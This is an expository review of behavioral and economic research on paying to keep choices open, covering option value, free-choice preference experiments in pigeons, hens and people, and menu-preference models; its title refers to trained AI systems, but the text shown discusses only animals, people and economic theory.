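# Do humans and animals pay to keep choices available? The behavioral evidence and what it suggests about trained AI systems

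## What an option is worth and how overpaying for one is measured

People and animals often give something up to keep a choice open. A traveller pays extra for a ticket that she can cancel. A family chooses a more expensive health plan because it covers more hospitals, though none of them is ill. In laboratory experiments, the sacrifice is smaller and easier to count, such as a few points, a little money or some food. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, cite earlier experiments that found a preference for choosing in rats, pigeons, monkeys and people. Computer scientists have begun to look for similar behavior in artificial agents. Researchers ask when giving something up for options makes sense and when it is wasteful. They also ask whether a learner that at first wants options only for what they lead to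 can come to want them for their own sake.

In this literature, an option is an action or outcome that a decision maker can still choose later. Its option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later, after learning more, instead of settling now. This value has an exact formula, which gives a standard for judging any payment.

### The value of choosing later

Economists worked the idea out in the 1970s for decisions about land. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate it with a planner who can develop a wild tract now or leave it alone. Development is irreversible. The future benefits of the tract are uncertain, but the planner will learn them before the second period begins. If she preserves the tract now, she can still go either way later; if she develops it, she has nothing left to decide. For any two options A and B, the value of keeping both open is

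option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what a person can expect if she finds out what A and B are worth and then takes the better one. The second is what she can expect if she commits today to whichever looks better on average.

Suppose A is worth 60 for certain, while B has a 0.3 probability of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The chooser will learn B's value before she has to decide.

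| | B turns out to be worth 100 (probability 0.3) | B turns out to be worth 0 (probability 0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on A now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Settle on B now | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Keep both, learn, then choose | 100 | 60 | 72 |

Keeping both options is worth 72, while A alone is worth 60, so the option value is 12. All of it comes from the three cases in ten in which B beats A by 40. Paying up to 12 to keep B available is sound, even though B is worth half as much as A on average, but a fee of 15 would be 3 too much.

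Wasteful option-keeping means paying more to keep an option than its option value, given what the subject knows when paying. How the option turns out doesn't affect whether the payment was wasteful. A chooser who pays 10 and then finds that B is worth nothing has lost 10, but she made no mistake. If she pays 15 and B turns out to be worth 100, she still overpaid, even though she ends with 85, more than the 60 she could have had.

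Option value is never negative. Anyone who keeps both options can still take the one she would have chosen anyway, so before any fee she does at least as well. Fisher and Hanemann stress that this result does not depend on a dislike of risk, and the example above uses only averages. Their own example, which is partly hypothetical, is a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Preserving its habitat might one day yield a cheaper crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion, and still find an option value of $0.328 billion. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the fact that she would learn more later would develop if the immediate benefits were greater by any amount.

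### When the value falls to zero

An option has this kind of value only if the outcome is uncertain, the chooser learns more about it before choosing, and she is free to act on what she learns. In the example, the 12 disappears if B is worth 30 for certain, because nobody would switch to B. It also disappears if B remains a gamble but she must decide before she sees how it ends, because A then always looks better. And it disappears if she finds out in time but a rule obliges her to take A.

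The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, says that delay gains nothing where further study cannot resolve the ignorance. It also stresses irreversibility. If the chooser could get B back later at no cost, she would have no reason to pay to keep it now, even though B would be just as useful to her. Waiting can also cause losses. In the OECD's example of climate policy, postponing a decision saves money that might turn out to be misspent, but damage from warming builds up in the meantime. The formula gives the gross benefit of keeping a choice open, so any such losses must be subtracted from it.

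Experimenters rely most on the case in which the options are known to be equal. If A and B are both worth 60 for certain, the subject gets 60 either way, so being able to choose adds nothing. Choice can still add value when the options are equal only on average. Suppose two independent gambles each pay 100 or nothing on the toss of a coin, so that each is worth 50 on average. A subject who sees both results before choosing will find at least one winner three times in four. She can expect 75, so the option value is 25. An experiment that offers equal gambles therefore has to make sure that the subject learns nothing useful before choosing.

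The quantity defined here has several names. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, as the OECD explains, and use "option value" for a different quantity, which arises from risk aversion and can be negative. In investment it is usually called real option value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British manual for appraising public spending, recommends real options analysis for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that estimated probabilities can make the results look more accurate than they are. Laboratory researchers don't have to estimate the probabilities because they set them.

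### Measuring an overpayment

The most common design has two stages. In the first, the subject decides whether the second will be a free choice or a forced one. A free choice lets it pick among two or more rewarded actions, and a forced choice allows only one. The experimenter gradually raises the reward for the forced choice. The choice premium is the reward the subject gives up in order to choose for itself.

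In one experiment by Munuera and colleagues, 36 people could go to a free stage, where they chose between an image that paid off 75% of the time and one that paid off 25% of the time, or to a forced stage, where the computer chose the image. When the forced image also paid off 75% of the time, people chose the free stage in 68% of trials. As the forced image improved to 85% and then 95%, the preference shrank and reversed. The researchers estimated that the average subject would be indifferent when the forced image paid off 88% of the time, which is 17% more than the best free image. During training, people had already learned how often each image paid off, and they kept picking the better one afterward. They had nothing left to find out, so the option value of the free stage was about zero and the formula explains none of the premium. The 17% is a group estimate, and individuals differed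 widely.

A premium also depends on what happens if the subject does not choose. The option value formula compares choosing later with making the best choice now. Many experiments instead compare choosing with having somebody else choose, which can make a much higher price reasonable. In the worked example, if a coin toss would otherwise decide between A and B, the subject could expect only 45 from the toss and could reasonably pay up to 27 to avoid it. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, similarly define the instrumental benefit of choosing as the value of the best alternative minus the average value of what the subject believes a delegate would pick.

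Their method sets that benefit to zero. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries, with one of the prizes adjusted until they could estimate the point at which the person found the lotteries equally good. Then they offered that matched pair and measured what the person would pay to pick one herself instead of letting another participant pick. Since she valued both lotteries equally, picking for herself could not get her one she valued more. Across 1,422 people, the average payment was 5.0% of the expected value at stake. Of these people, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing, and 27.1% had a negative choice premium, meaning they would pay to have someone else choose.

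Matched pairs show whether people pay when the option value is zero, but not whether they overpay when it is positive. Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024) measure this directly in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice*. They split the worth of a set of products into the expected utility of the single product one would pick today and the option value of picking later, and attach a weight, γ (gamma), to the option value. A person who counts option value correctly has a γ of 1. In the worked example, a γ of 1.25 would raise the highest acceptable fee from 12 to 15. Gorji and colleagues did not firmly predict whether people would give option value too much weight or too little. People might overrate flexibility because it leaves them in control, or underrate it because imagining every future choice is hard work. In four experiments, they found that people gave it too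 much weight.

They also found that people do not take stated probabilities at face value, which makes it harder to say whether a fee is wasteful. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 who treats a 30% chance as 37.5% will pay 15 to keep B. That fee is too high for the stated chance but correct for the chance she perceives. Gorji and colleagues include both distortions in their model to avoid counting every misjudged probability as a love of flexibility.

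People can also undervalue options. Yavas and Sirmans (2005) offered people an investment that they could make immediately or delay, and most invested too early, losing the benefit of waiting. When similar investors had to bid against others for the right to invest, their bids generally reflected the value of the option. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people generally overvalue open options. How the choice is presented seems to matter a good deal.

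### Three reasons for paying

A subject that pays to keep an option may have calculated, however roughly, that the option is worth the price. Or it may be following a learned proxy, which is something a learner comes to pursue because it used to go with reward, whether or not it still does. For example, an animal that has usually eaten better when it had two levers to choose from may come to prefer two levers to one without calculating anything. A third possibility is that the subject values having the choice for its own sake.

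Instrumental value is worth that comes only from the outcomes a thing helps to obtain, and intrinsic value is worth that a decision maker places on a thing beyond those outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, which is good perhaps because it pleases them, and so on until the explanation reaches something good for its own sake. Experimenters try to find out what a subject will give something up for when it leads to nothing else, a more modest aim than the philosophers' one of establishing what really is good for its own sake. Economics has traditionally treated the value of options as instrumental. *Freedom counts*, by Ferreira et al., explains that the standard practice is to rank a set of options by its best member, so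 an extra option is worth something only if it leads to a better choice. Formal theories of menus, the sets from which a decision maker will later choose, start from that rule.

The reasons for paying should lead to different behavior once options stop being useful. A subject that pays because of a calculation should stop as soon as it understands that the options are equal or that there is nothing left to learn. Munuera and colleagues make the same point about curiosity and exploration, arguing that a person who chooses in order to find things out should lose interest once she has found them out. A subject that pays because of a learned proxy should continue after the change. If it still adjusts to results, its payments will fade over many trials as it discovers that the fee brings nothing back, but if it has stopped learning, it will pay for as long as the familiar situation comes up. A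 subject that values choice intrinsically should keep paying despite full understanding and long experience, although it may still refuse when the price gets too high. From outside, a learned proxy in a subject that has stopped learning looks exactly like intrinsic value, and perhaps only the subject's history can distinguish the two.

Researchers on animal learning have faced a version of this problem for decades when distinguishing goal-directed actions from habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavor of liquid food that their lever presses had earned, then counted presses with no food available. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on another flavor, so their pressing still depended on the value of the outcome. A mouse acting from habit would have pressed as much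 after either flavor. Another standard test reverses the relation between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined this test in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

Neither test is foolproof in people. Long training shifts animals from goal-directed to habitual behavior, but Molinero and colleagues note that this shift has been hard to reproduce in humans, and their own test failed to detect it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out that if the experimenter has not devalued the reward enough, people keep working for it because they still want it, and the experimenter mistakes this for a habit. Similarly, a subject who keeps paying after the options have become equal may not have noticed the change, or may not believe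 it.

*Distinguishing between intrinsic and instrumental sources of the value of choice* (2024) reports two experiments, each with 100 people, that varied how much participants' actions affected what they received. Participants showed a marked preference for choosing, but it weakened when their actions no longer determined the outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with a purely intrinsic value of choice, because such a preference should have stayed the same. Participants may have calculated what choosing was worth, but they may also have been unlearning a habit of treating choice as a proxy for better outcomes, or had a mixture of motives.

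An observer can learn much less from a single payment. In the worked example, someone might pay 10 to keep B because she calculated what the option was worth, because paying such fees has worked out well for her before, or because she enjoys having two things to choose from and hasn't considered the odds. A payment of 15 exceeds the option value, but the reason for it is still unclear, since 3 units of intrinsic value, an old habit or the inflated probability of 37.5% would each produce it. The payments in the 2004 door experiments, where people paid to stop options from disappearing, are ambiguous in the same way. To separate the reasons, an experimenter has to change how useful the options are, check that the subject has understood, and then track how much the subject pays over time.

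A person's choices from sets of options, however many are recorded, cannot show what having those options is worth to her. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) give the formal reason in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. Let U(X, x) be the worth to her of choosing x from the set X, and add any quantity W(X) that depends only on the set, such as the pleasure or anxiety of having a wide choice. The addition changes the worth of every alternative in a set by the same amount, so she chooses exactly as before, and her choices carry no information about W. Researchers could instead ask her to choose between sets, as most of the payment experiments do in some form. Bernheim and colleagues object that this is also an act of choosing, with its own pleasures and discomforts. If she gives up some options voluntarily, she has still exercised her autonomy, and her decision does not reveal how she would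 feel if someone else had taken them away.

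## Rats, pigeons and macaques offered free or forced choice, 1970 to 2004

In 1970 the psychologists Voss and Homzie let rats choose between two paths through a maze that led to the same reward. One path branched farther on, so a rat could pick its own route to the food, while the other had no branch. The rats tended to take the branching path, and Voss and Homzie concluded that choice had a value of its own. Munuera and colleagues, who used the same two-stage design with people, consider that conclusion open to debate. The branching path also offered more to explore, so a rat might have taken it out of curiosity or a liking for variety.

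Such explanations are hard to exclude in a maze. The psychologist A. Charles Catania instead studied the question in a simpler setting, a chamber in which a pigeon pecks at lit keys for food. The experimenter controls how soon the food comes, how much comes and what the bird sees in the meantime, and the bird makes the same decision repeatedly.

### How a pigeon shows a preference

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, used a chamber with six keys, each of which lights up from behind and registers pecks. His method, the concurrent-chain schedule, has two stages. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, a thesis that repeated the experiment with hens, gives the timings:

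1. Two white keys, the initial keys, light up. Each has its own timer, which runs out after an unpredictable interval averaging 30 seconds.
2. The first peck on a white key after its timer has run out turns both white keys off and lights the terminal keys belonging to that side.
3. After 20 seconds, the next peck on a lit terminal key brings a few seconds of food.
4. The white keys light up again.

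On one side, two terminal keys light up and a peck on either can bring the food, so the bird has a free choice. On the other side, only one key lights up, so the choice is forced. The wait and the amount of food are the same on both sides.

The bird cannot tell which timer will run out next, so it moves back and forth between the white keys. Researchers measure its preference by the share of pecks each key receives. If two-thirds go to the left key, the bird prefers whatever that key leads to by two to one. Catania, Ono and de Souza (2005), in *Free-Choice Preference When One Alternative Is Rarely or Never Chosen*, explain that researchers don't simply count pecks in the condition they are interested in because a schedule that rewards fast pecking will produce it whether or not the bird likes being there. The white keys follow the same kind of schedule, so a difference between them should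 reflect what comes afterward. Many pigeons also favor one side of the chamber, so the experimenter swaps the free and forced sides from time to time and looks for a shift in pecking.

Catania's pigeons pecked more for two lit keys than for one. Goldsmith replotted the results for the three birds, Pigeons 53, 211 and 280, and found that the share of pecks moved toward free choice 20 of the 21 times the sides changed.

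However, two lit keys also give the bird more light and color than one, and perhaps more to look at. Catania tested whether his pigeons would still prefer two lit keys to one if he made one of the two useless, but this introduced another difference. If the keys had different colors, the birds could now tell from the colors which key would be rewarded, and they turned out to like informative colors as well.

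Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, avoided the problem by lighting four keys in every terminal stage. Only pecks on green keys could produce food. The free-choice side had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice side had one green and three red. Both sides therefore had the same number of lit keys, the same two colors and one key that differed from the rest, and the colors carried the same amount of information. All four birds still preferred the free-choice side.

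The preference for free choice persisted when Catania and Sagvolden fixed the odd key in one position, sometimes where the birds had pecked a lot and sometimes where they had pecked little. Its strength did not vary systematically with how much or how accurately the birds pecked. These results count against the objection that one green key among three red ones is simply harder to find or awkwardly placed. Catania and Sagvolden also varied the wait for food from 10 to 20 to 30 seconds, and according to Goldsmith, the preference grew over these conditions in two of the four birds.

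Two keys also give a pigeon twice the area to peck at as one key of the same size, so perhaps the birds liked a bigger target. Catania and Reich (1982) made a preliminary study of this in *Key Area Versus Number of Keys in the Pigeon's Preference*, and Cerutti and Catania (1997) followed it up in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, using small, medium (the ordinary size) and large keys. Pigeons typically preferred one medium key to one small key, but were indifferent between medium and large. Given one large key or two medium ones with the same total area, they reliably chose the two, so area alone cannot explain the preference. But the preference had a limit, since most birds chose one medium key over two small ones, again with the same total area.

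### How strong the preference is

Pigeons' preference for free choice is weak. Catania, Ono and de Souza report that when free choice competes with forced choice, the share of pecks typically differs by 0.1 or less. In their example, a bird makes 52.5% of its pecks on the left key when free choice is there, and 47.5% when free choice has moved to the right. A pigeon would have about the same preference for a key that brought 52.5 rewards an hour over one that brought 47.5.

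The birds in these experiments could favor free choice and lose almost no rewards, so that comparison doesn't show that they would give up about 10% of their rewards for it. Both timers keep running while the bird pecks at one key, so an occasional peck on the other collects whatever has come due there. Catania and his coworkers mostly kept the rewards equal, which is a good way to show that a preference exists but not to measure how much a bird would give up for it. Suzuki came closer to measuring this in a 1997 experiment with people, which Goldsmith describes. Participants who worked for points preferred free choice when it earned them at least as many points as forced choice. When it earned them fewer, they had no preference, as if having a choice made up for the missing points.

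Catania, Ono and de Souza used the method to test whether an alternative adds value even if the animal never takes it. They liken this to asking whether a diner who always orders seafood would still slightly prefer a restaurant that also serves meat. They first taught five pigeons, one key at a time, that green produced food after 20 seconds, yellow after 40 seconds and red never. Then they offered green with yellow on one side and green with red on the other. On both sides, the birds pecked green almost exclusively and got all their food from it, so the yellow key's option value was zero.

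The pigeons nonetheless shifted toward the side with the yellow key. Pigeons 70 and 72 shifted only a little, and Pigeon 43's preference was temporary. Pigeon 41 also shifted, and it never pecked yellow or red in any of its sessions with this comparison, though its behavior later became erratic. For Pigeons 70, 72 and 40, the preference fell when the researchers removed the yellow key and returned when they restored it. While yellow was absent, the birds chose between green alone and green with red, and they showed no sign of disliking red. Such a dislike would have looked just like a preference for choice.

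Of the 12 shifts, 10 went the way the researchers predicted. If each shift were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because shifts within one bird aren't independent. A share of pecks that has drifted up by chance will probably come down next. The researchers also left two pilot birds out of the main results, one because of equipment faults and the other because it pecked the left key so heavily that no other effect was visible. They compare this to biologists discarding a tissue preparation that has died. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but with so few birds, decisions about which ones to keep can affect the results a good deal.

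Goldsmith tested the idea in six hens. As with the pigeons, when free choice switched sides, the hens' pecking mostly shifted with it. But Hen 11.6, which responded most strongly, changed its share of left pecks by an average of 0.127 between conditions, while Hen 11.5 changed by only 0.024. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation alone would put them somewhat above zero.

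The two timers ran separately, so a hen that pecked more on the free-choice side also tended to get more of its food there, which might have strengthened its preference for that side. Goldsmith addressed this weakness in a second experiment by stopping each timer while a terminal stage was waiting on the other side. The hens then had to visit both sides to keep getting food, and they received about half of it from each. Most shifts still went toward free choice, but the largest average change fell to 0.069.

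| Experiment | Birds | Shifts in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Catania, first experiment | 3 pigeons | 20 of 21 |
| Catania, Ono and de Souza | 5 pigeons | 10 of 12 |
| Goldsmith, separate timers | 6 hens | 38 of 42 |
| Goldsmith, linked timers | 6 hens | 33 of 42 |

Goldsmith suspected that the linked timers had hidden part of the preference by forcing the hens to peck on the less attractive side. A third experiment shortened the average wait at the white keys from 30 to 10 seconds, a change that had made other preferences more extreme in earlier research. The shorter wait did not restore the original effect, so uneven feeding may have inflated the result of the first experiment.

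The hens made little use of the free choice they pecked to get. In most free-choice stages they settled on one key and switched far less often than they earned food. They were also usually slower to make their first peck when two keys were lit.

### When animals prefer no choice, or don't care

Pigeons will avoid a free choice when one of the options is a very small immediate reward. In *Escape from Freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) offered pigeons a red key that gave food immediately and a green key that gave 4 seconds of food after a delay. The free-choice side had both keys, and the forced-choice side had only green. When red gave 2 seconds of food, the birds always took it and strongly preferred the free-choice side. The experimenters then reduced red's reward in steps to a quarter of a second. The birds began to pick green even when red was available, so they behaved much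 the same on both sides, but they now strongly preferred the forced-choice side.

Hayes and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. The amount of food the birds obtained did not account for the result. Neither did a dislike of the red key when it appeared outside a choice, or a dislike of displays with more than one key. To check whether the birds were merely following a position, they swapped the red and green keys at random in a further experiment. The birds still preferred the forced side.

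In both experiments one side had an extra key that was worse than green and that the birds rarely or never chose, yet they preferred that side when the extra key was yellow and avoided it when the key was red. The obvious difference is that yellow meant a longer wait, while red offered a tiny reward at once. A hungry pigeon is unlikely to peck at yellow on impulse but might well peck at red, and in other experiments pigeons have committed themselves in advance so that they could not take a small immediate reward. It is hard to say whether Hayes's birds were avoiding temptation in this sense, but they were not simply preferring whichever side had more keys that gave food.

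Ono (2004), in *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, found that even ordinary free choice becomes less attractive to pigeons that have just had a lot of it. Before the test, some birds had only forced choices on both sides, some had only free choices, and a third group had a combination of the two across sessions. In the test, the birds quickly came to prefer the kind of terminal stage they had not experienced recently, so those that had had only free choices moved toward forced choice. The same shifts appeared in a second experiment, where each terminal stage ended in reinforcement only half of the time, though not right at the start of testing. Ono concluded that recent experience mattered more than whether a choice was free or forced.

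A preference for whatever has recently been missing could explain some of the earlier findings, such as Pigeon 43's brief interest in the yellow key, but not all of them. When Catania, Ono and de Souza removed the yellow key, green alone became the new arrangement, yet the birds moved away from it.

*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) revived a much simpler explanation. A pigeon that likes the left terminal key can have it every time in a free-choice stage, but only half of the time in a forced-choice stage where the lit key changes position at random. The bird will therefore appear to prefer choice even if it only prefers that position. The experiment tested 11 pigeons with terminal stages that delivered a reward half of the time, whatever the bird did. Three significantly preferred to choose, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred not to choose. Of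 the three that preferred choice, two strongly favored one of the terminal positions.

Goldsmith's hens are open to the same suspicion. Two of them favored the right-hand key in free-choice stages, and another favored certain colors. Goldsmith argued that this could not have affected the results because the procedure varied colors and positions systematically. But because of that variation, the forced-choice stage often lacked the hen's favorite, while the free-choice stage always contained it. The yellow-key experiment is less open to this suspicion, since green was always on the middle key and the birds pecked it on both sides. Catania and Sagvolden's tests with fixed positions also count against the explanation. Still, only 3 of the 11 pigeons in the 2026 experiment showed the effect, so it is doubtful that every pigeon has it.

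Suzuki extended the comparison of free and forced choice to macaques in 1999, and Munuera and colleagues include monkeys among the animals that prefer to choose. Monkeys, too, may prefer a free stage only because it lets them select a favorite position or order. Later experimenters therefore used yoked controls, in which a computer repeated the monkey's own earlier selections. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* reports that the monkeys still preferred to choose.

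### Learned or inherited

Catania and Sagvolden offered two explanations for the preference. The first is that animals may learn it. What an animal wants varies from moment to moment, and is more likely to be available when it has several alternatives than when it has one. With enough experience, the animal may come to treat the number of keys as a proxy for getting what it wants, and seek out free choice even when every key gives the same reward. The second explanation is that the preference may have evolved. A food source can run out, or a competitor can take it, so animals that stayed near a second source may have left more offspring. A pigeon could then be born with a preference for choice, or a readiness to acquire one, even if it had never benefited from a second key itself.

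Pigeons' preference for free choice does not reliably increase with the number of alternatives. Catania, Ono and de Souza thought this was a problem for the learning explanation, because an animal that had learned that more alternatives are better should presumably prefer four keys to two. The finding also makes it less likely that the birds are drawn by the number of colors they associate with food. Suzuki found the opposite in people, whose preference for free choice increased with the number of alternatives in experiments that offered up to five.

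The pigeon finding may be weaker evidence than it looks. If the appeal of each key at a given moment is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, a single key is worth 0.50 on average. The best of *n* keys is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), which gives 0.67 for two keys, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. The second key adds most of the benefit, and the fourth adds less than a third as much as the second. When the whole preference amounts to a few pecks in a hundred, a difference of that size between three keys and four would be very hard to detect. The objection also applies to the evolutionary explanation, since a third or fourth source of food still gives some protection against losing the others.

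The amount of practice does not show whether the preference is learned or innate either. Catania's pigeons had been through 144 pilot sessions, against 14 days of training for Goldsmith's hens, and the pigeons' preference was slightly more consistent. One hen lost its preference when Goldsmith cut the sessions in each condition from 14 to 7. This would be expected if birds learn to like choice, but a bird born with the preference would also need time to discover which white key led to a choice. The five pigeons in the yellow-key experiment had previously learned only to peck a white key, so they had not learned to like choice in earlier experiments, though they could have learned it elsewhere. To separate the explanations, someone would have to raise birds from hatching without ever letting them benefit from a second source of food, then test whether they still pecked for two keys.

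## Economic theories of wanting more options and wanting fewer, 1974 to 2001

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that an irreversible act carries an extra cost when useful information is still to come. This cost is the lost value of keeping the choice open, called option value.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary business investment, as Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Fisher's example is a factory that costs 1,000 to build and makes one widget a year forever. The interest rate is 10% a year, and a widget sells for 100 this year. From next year on, the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal probability. The expected revenue is worth 1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of 100. A firm that waits a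 year will build only if the price has gone up, in which case its profit will be 650. Since the chance of that is one half, the expected profit from waiting, discounted by one year, is 295, which is 195 more than from building now.

Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts missed this by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average, and admits to being one of them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) ran a laboratory test of Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more before their next decision will take a more reversible position now. Their data strongly supported it.

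### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

In these problems the chooser is waiting for news about the world. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences between menus, which could also reflect a person's uncertainty about what she herself will want. Under the standard rule, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so combining two menus can never produce something better than both. Kreps dropped that restriction. He required that a menu be at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and allowed the combination to be strictly better than either part. In the form that economists now commonly use, the value of a menu A is

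U(A) = Σ μ(s) × max over x in A of U_s(x)

where s stands for a possible future state of the chooser's tastes, μ(s) for its probability and U_s(x) for what item x would be worth to her in that state. She values the menu by its best item in each state and then averages.

Take a diner who books a restaurant in the morning, before she knows how hungry she will be.

| Menu | Ordinary day (probability 0.7) | Hungry day (probability 0.3) | Average |
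|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Burger only | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

She would pay up to 1.8 to have the burger as well as the salad. Now suppose the restaurant also offers soup, which is worth 7 to her on either day. The soup is better than the burger on average, but adding it to a menu that has both other dishes is worth nothing to her, because she would never order it. Adding it to a menu with only the salad would be worth 0.9, because she would order it on a hungry day.

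Researchers can use Kreps's model to separate the motives for wanting options. A person who fits the model pays nothing to have an item available if it would not be the best choice in any future state. Someone who does pay either values having the item available for its own sake or is making an error.

Uncertainty about future tastes is hard to test as an explanation for paying to keep options, because nobody else can see a person's future tastes. When someone pays for a longer menu, an experimenter can nearly always imagine a mood in which the extra item would be the best one. One remedy is to add an item that nobody would sensibly prefer in any mood, such as more work for the same pay. Another is to watch what people later choose. If uncertain tastes are the whole explanation, a person must sometimes choose each item she paid to add. She should also be willing to pay for any item she sometimes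 chooses, unless she is indifferent between it and something else on the menu.

The pigeons that shifted toward the side with a yellow key come close to failing this test, since they almost never pecked the yellow key. But a bird might still be prepared for the green key to stop working, even after a few weeks of reliable food.

### When a smaller menu is better

Nobody in Kreps's model would pay to make a menu shorter. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, proposed a model in which people would. Each item has two values. The first, u, is what the item is worth to the person when nothing else is available, and the second, v, is how strongly it tempts her at the moment of choice. The value of a menu A is

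U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

She later takes the item with the highest total of u and v. The menu's value is the u of that item minus the cost of self-control, which is the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she takes.

Suppose u is 10 for the salad and 4 for the burger, while v is 1 for the salad and 5 for the burger. The salad-only menu is worth 10 + 1 − 1 = 10. With both dishes on the menu, the salad totals 11 and the burger 9, so she eats the salad. The strongest temptation is now the burger's 5, so this menu is worth 11 − 5 = 6. She would pay up to 4 to have the burger taken off the menu, even though she wouldn't have eaten it.

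If the burger's v rises to 8, its total becomes 12 and she gives in and eats it. The menu with both dishes is then worth 4, the same as a menu with only the burger, and she would pay up to 6 to have the burger removed. Making the burger more tempting would not raise this figure, because she is already eating it.

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) contrasts Gul and Pesendorfer's model with older models of self-control, in which people give too much weight to the present. In the older models, a person cares only about what she ends up consuming, so she will pay to remove the burger from the menu only if she expects to eat it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may pay even if she wouldn't eat it, because resisting it is unpleasant. If she instead liked having options for their own sake, an item she never takes would make the menu better for her.

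An experimenter cannot tell from the diner's ranking of menus alone that she values the larger menu less because resisting the burger takes effort. A second diner might refuse the burger effortlessly on one day in three and eat it on the other two. For her, the menu with both dishes is worth a third of 10 plus two-thirds of 4, which is also 6. She ranks the three menus exactly as the first diner does and would pay the same 4 to remove the burger. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask what they expect to eat and then observe what they eat.

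Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the value of a combined menu always falls between the values of its two parts, a condition called set betweenness. This excludes the diner in the table above, who values salad and burger together more than either alone. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for both wanting more options and wanting fewer. In one version, a menu's value is a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which depends on the menu's best item by some standard. Kreps's model has only positive terms, while Gul and Pesendorfer's has one positive term, for u + v, and one negative term, for v. Dekel and colleagues also extended the analysis to menus of lotteries, which let them identify an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. In Kreps's original setting, many sets could explain the same preferences.

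The two motives can cancel out. Suppose that on ordinary days the burger only tempts the diner, and she loses 4 from having it on the menu, as before. On hungry days she really wants it, and she gains 6 from having it there. If 30% of days are hungry days, she loses 2.8 and gains 1.8 on average, so she would pay 1 to remove the burger. At 50% she would pay 1 to keep it, and at 40% she would pay nothing either way. An experimenter who saw her pay nothing might conclude that she didn't care about the burger, even though she had strong reasons both to keep it and to remove it.

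Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that set betweenness is too strict even for temptation. A burger might tempt the diner on some days and a cake on others. A menu with the salad and both temptations could then be worse than one with the salad and either temptation alone, which set betweenness forbids. Other economists have proposed that people prefer short menus because they expect to regret their choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) develops a related idea, in which the chooser compares what she took to what she could have had with perfect hindsight. A long menu can then be a burden even if nothing on it is tempting.

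### Laboratory tests

In an early experiment, *On Preference for Flexibility and Complexity Aversion*, Sonsino and Mandelbaum (2001) asked five groups to value savings plans that let the investor switch between indexing schemes before the plan ended. Plans with more schemes were more flexible but also more complicated, and people generally valued the larger menus more. This result alone doesn't distinguish Kreps's model from the standard rule, since a larger menu may contain a better item.

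Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, looked for people who would pay to have a combined menu rather than either of its parts. They recruited 239 workers online to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a High contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a Flex contract offered both targets. The workers tried each contract, then made a series of choices between contracts with small side payments attached. The experimenters applied one of those choices to a final round of work.

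Dean and McNeill excluded people whose answers showed that they weren't paying attention, which left 124. Of these, 35% would give up money to have Flex instead of either Low or High, compared with the 6% expected if people had answered at random. Another 32% valued Flex no more than the better of the other two contracts, and 19% had no strict preferences. Only 6% wanted a smaller menu, and 9% gave inconsistent answers. The exclusions removed nearly half of the sample, but they did not create the result, since 43% of the full sample wanted flexibility.

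People also tended to pay for targets they had used. Of those who would pay to add the low target to the High contract, 37% had stopped at 20 sums when they worked under Flex, compared with 9% of the others. For the high target, the figures were 77% and 42%. Uncertain tastes should produce this pattern, but each person had worked under Flex only once before answering, so the data cannot show that any one person would do 20 sums on some days and 50 on others. Someone who always did 50 and merely liked having the low target available would have been hard to detect.

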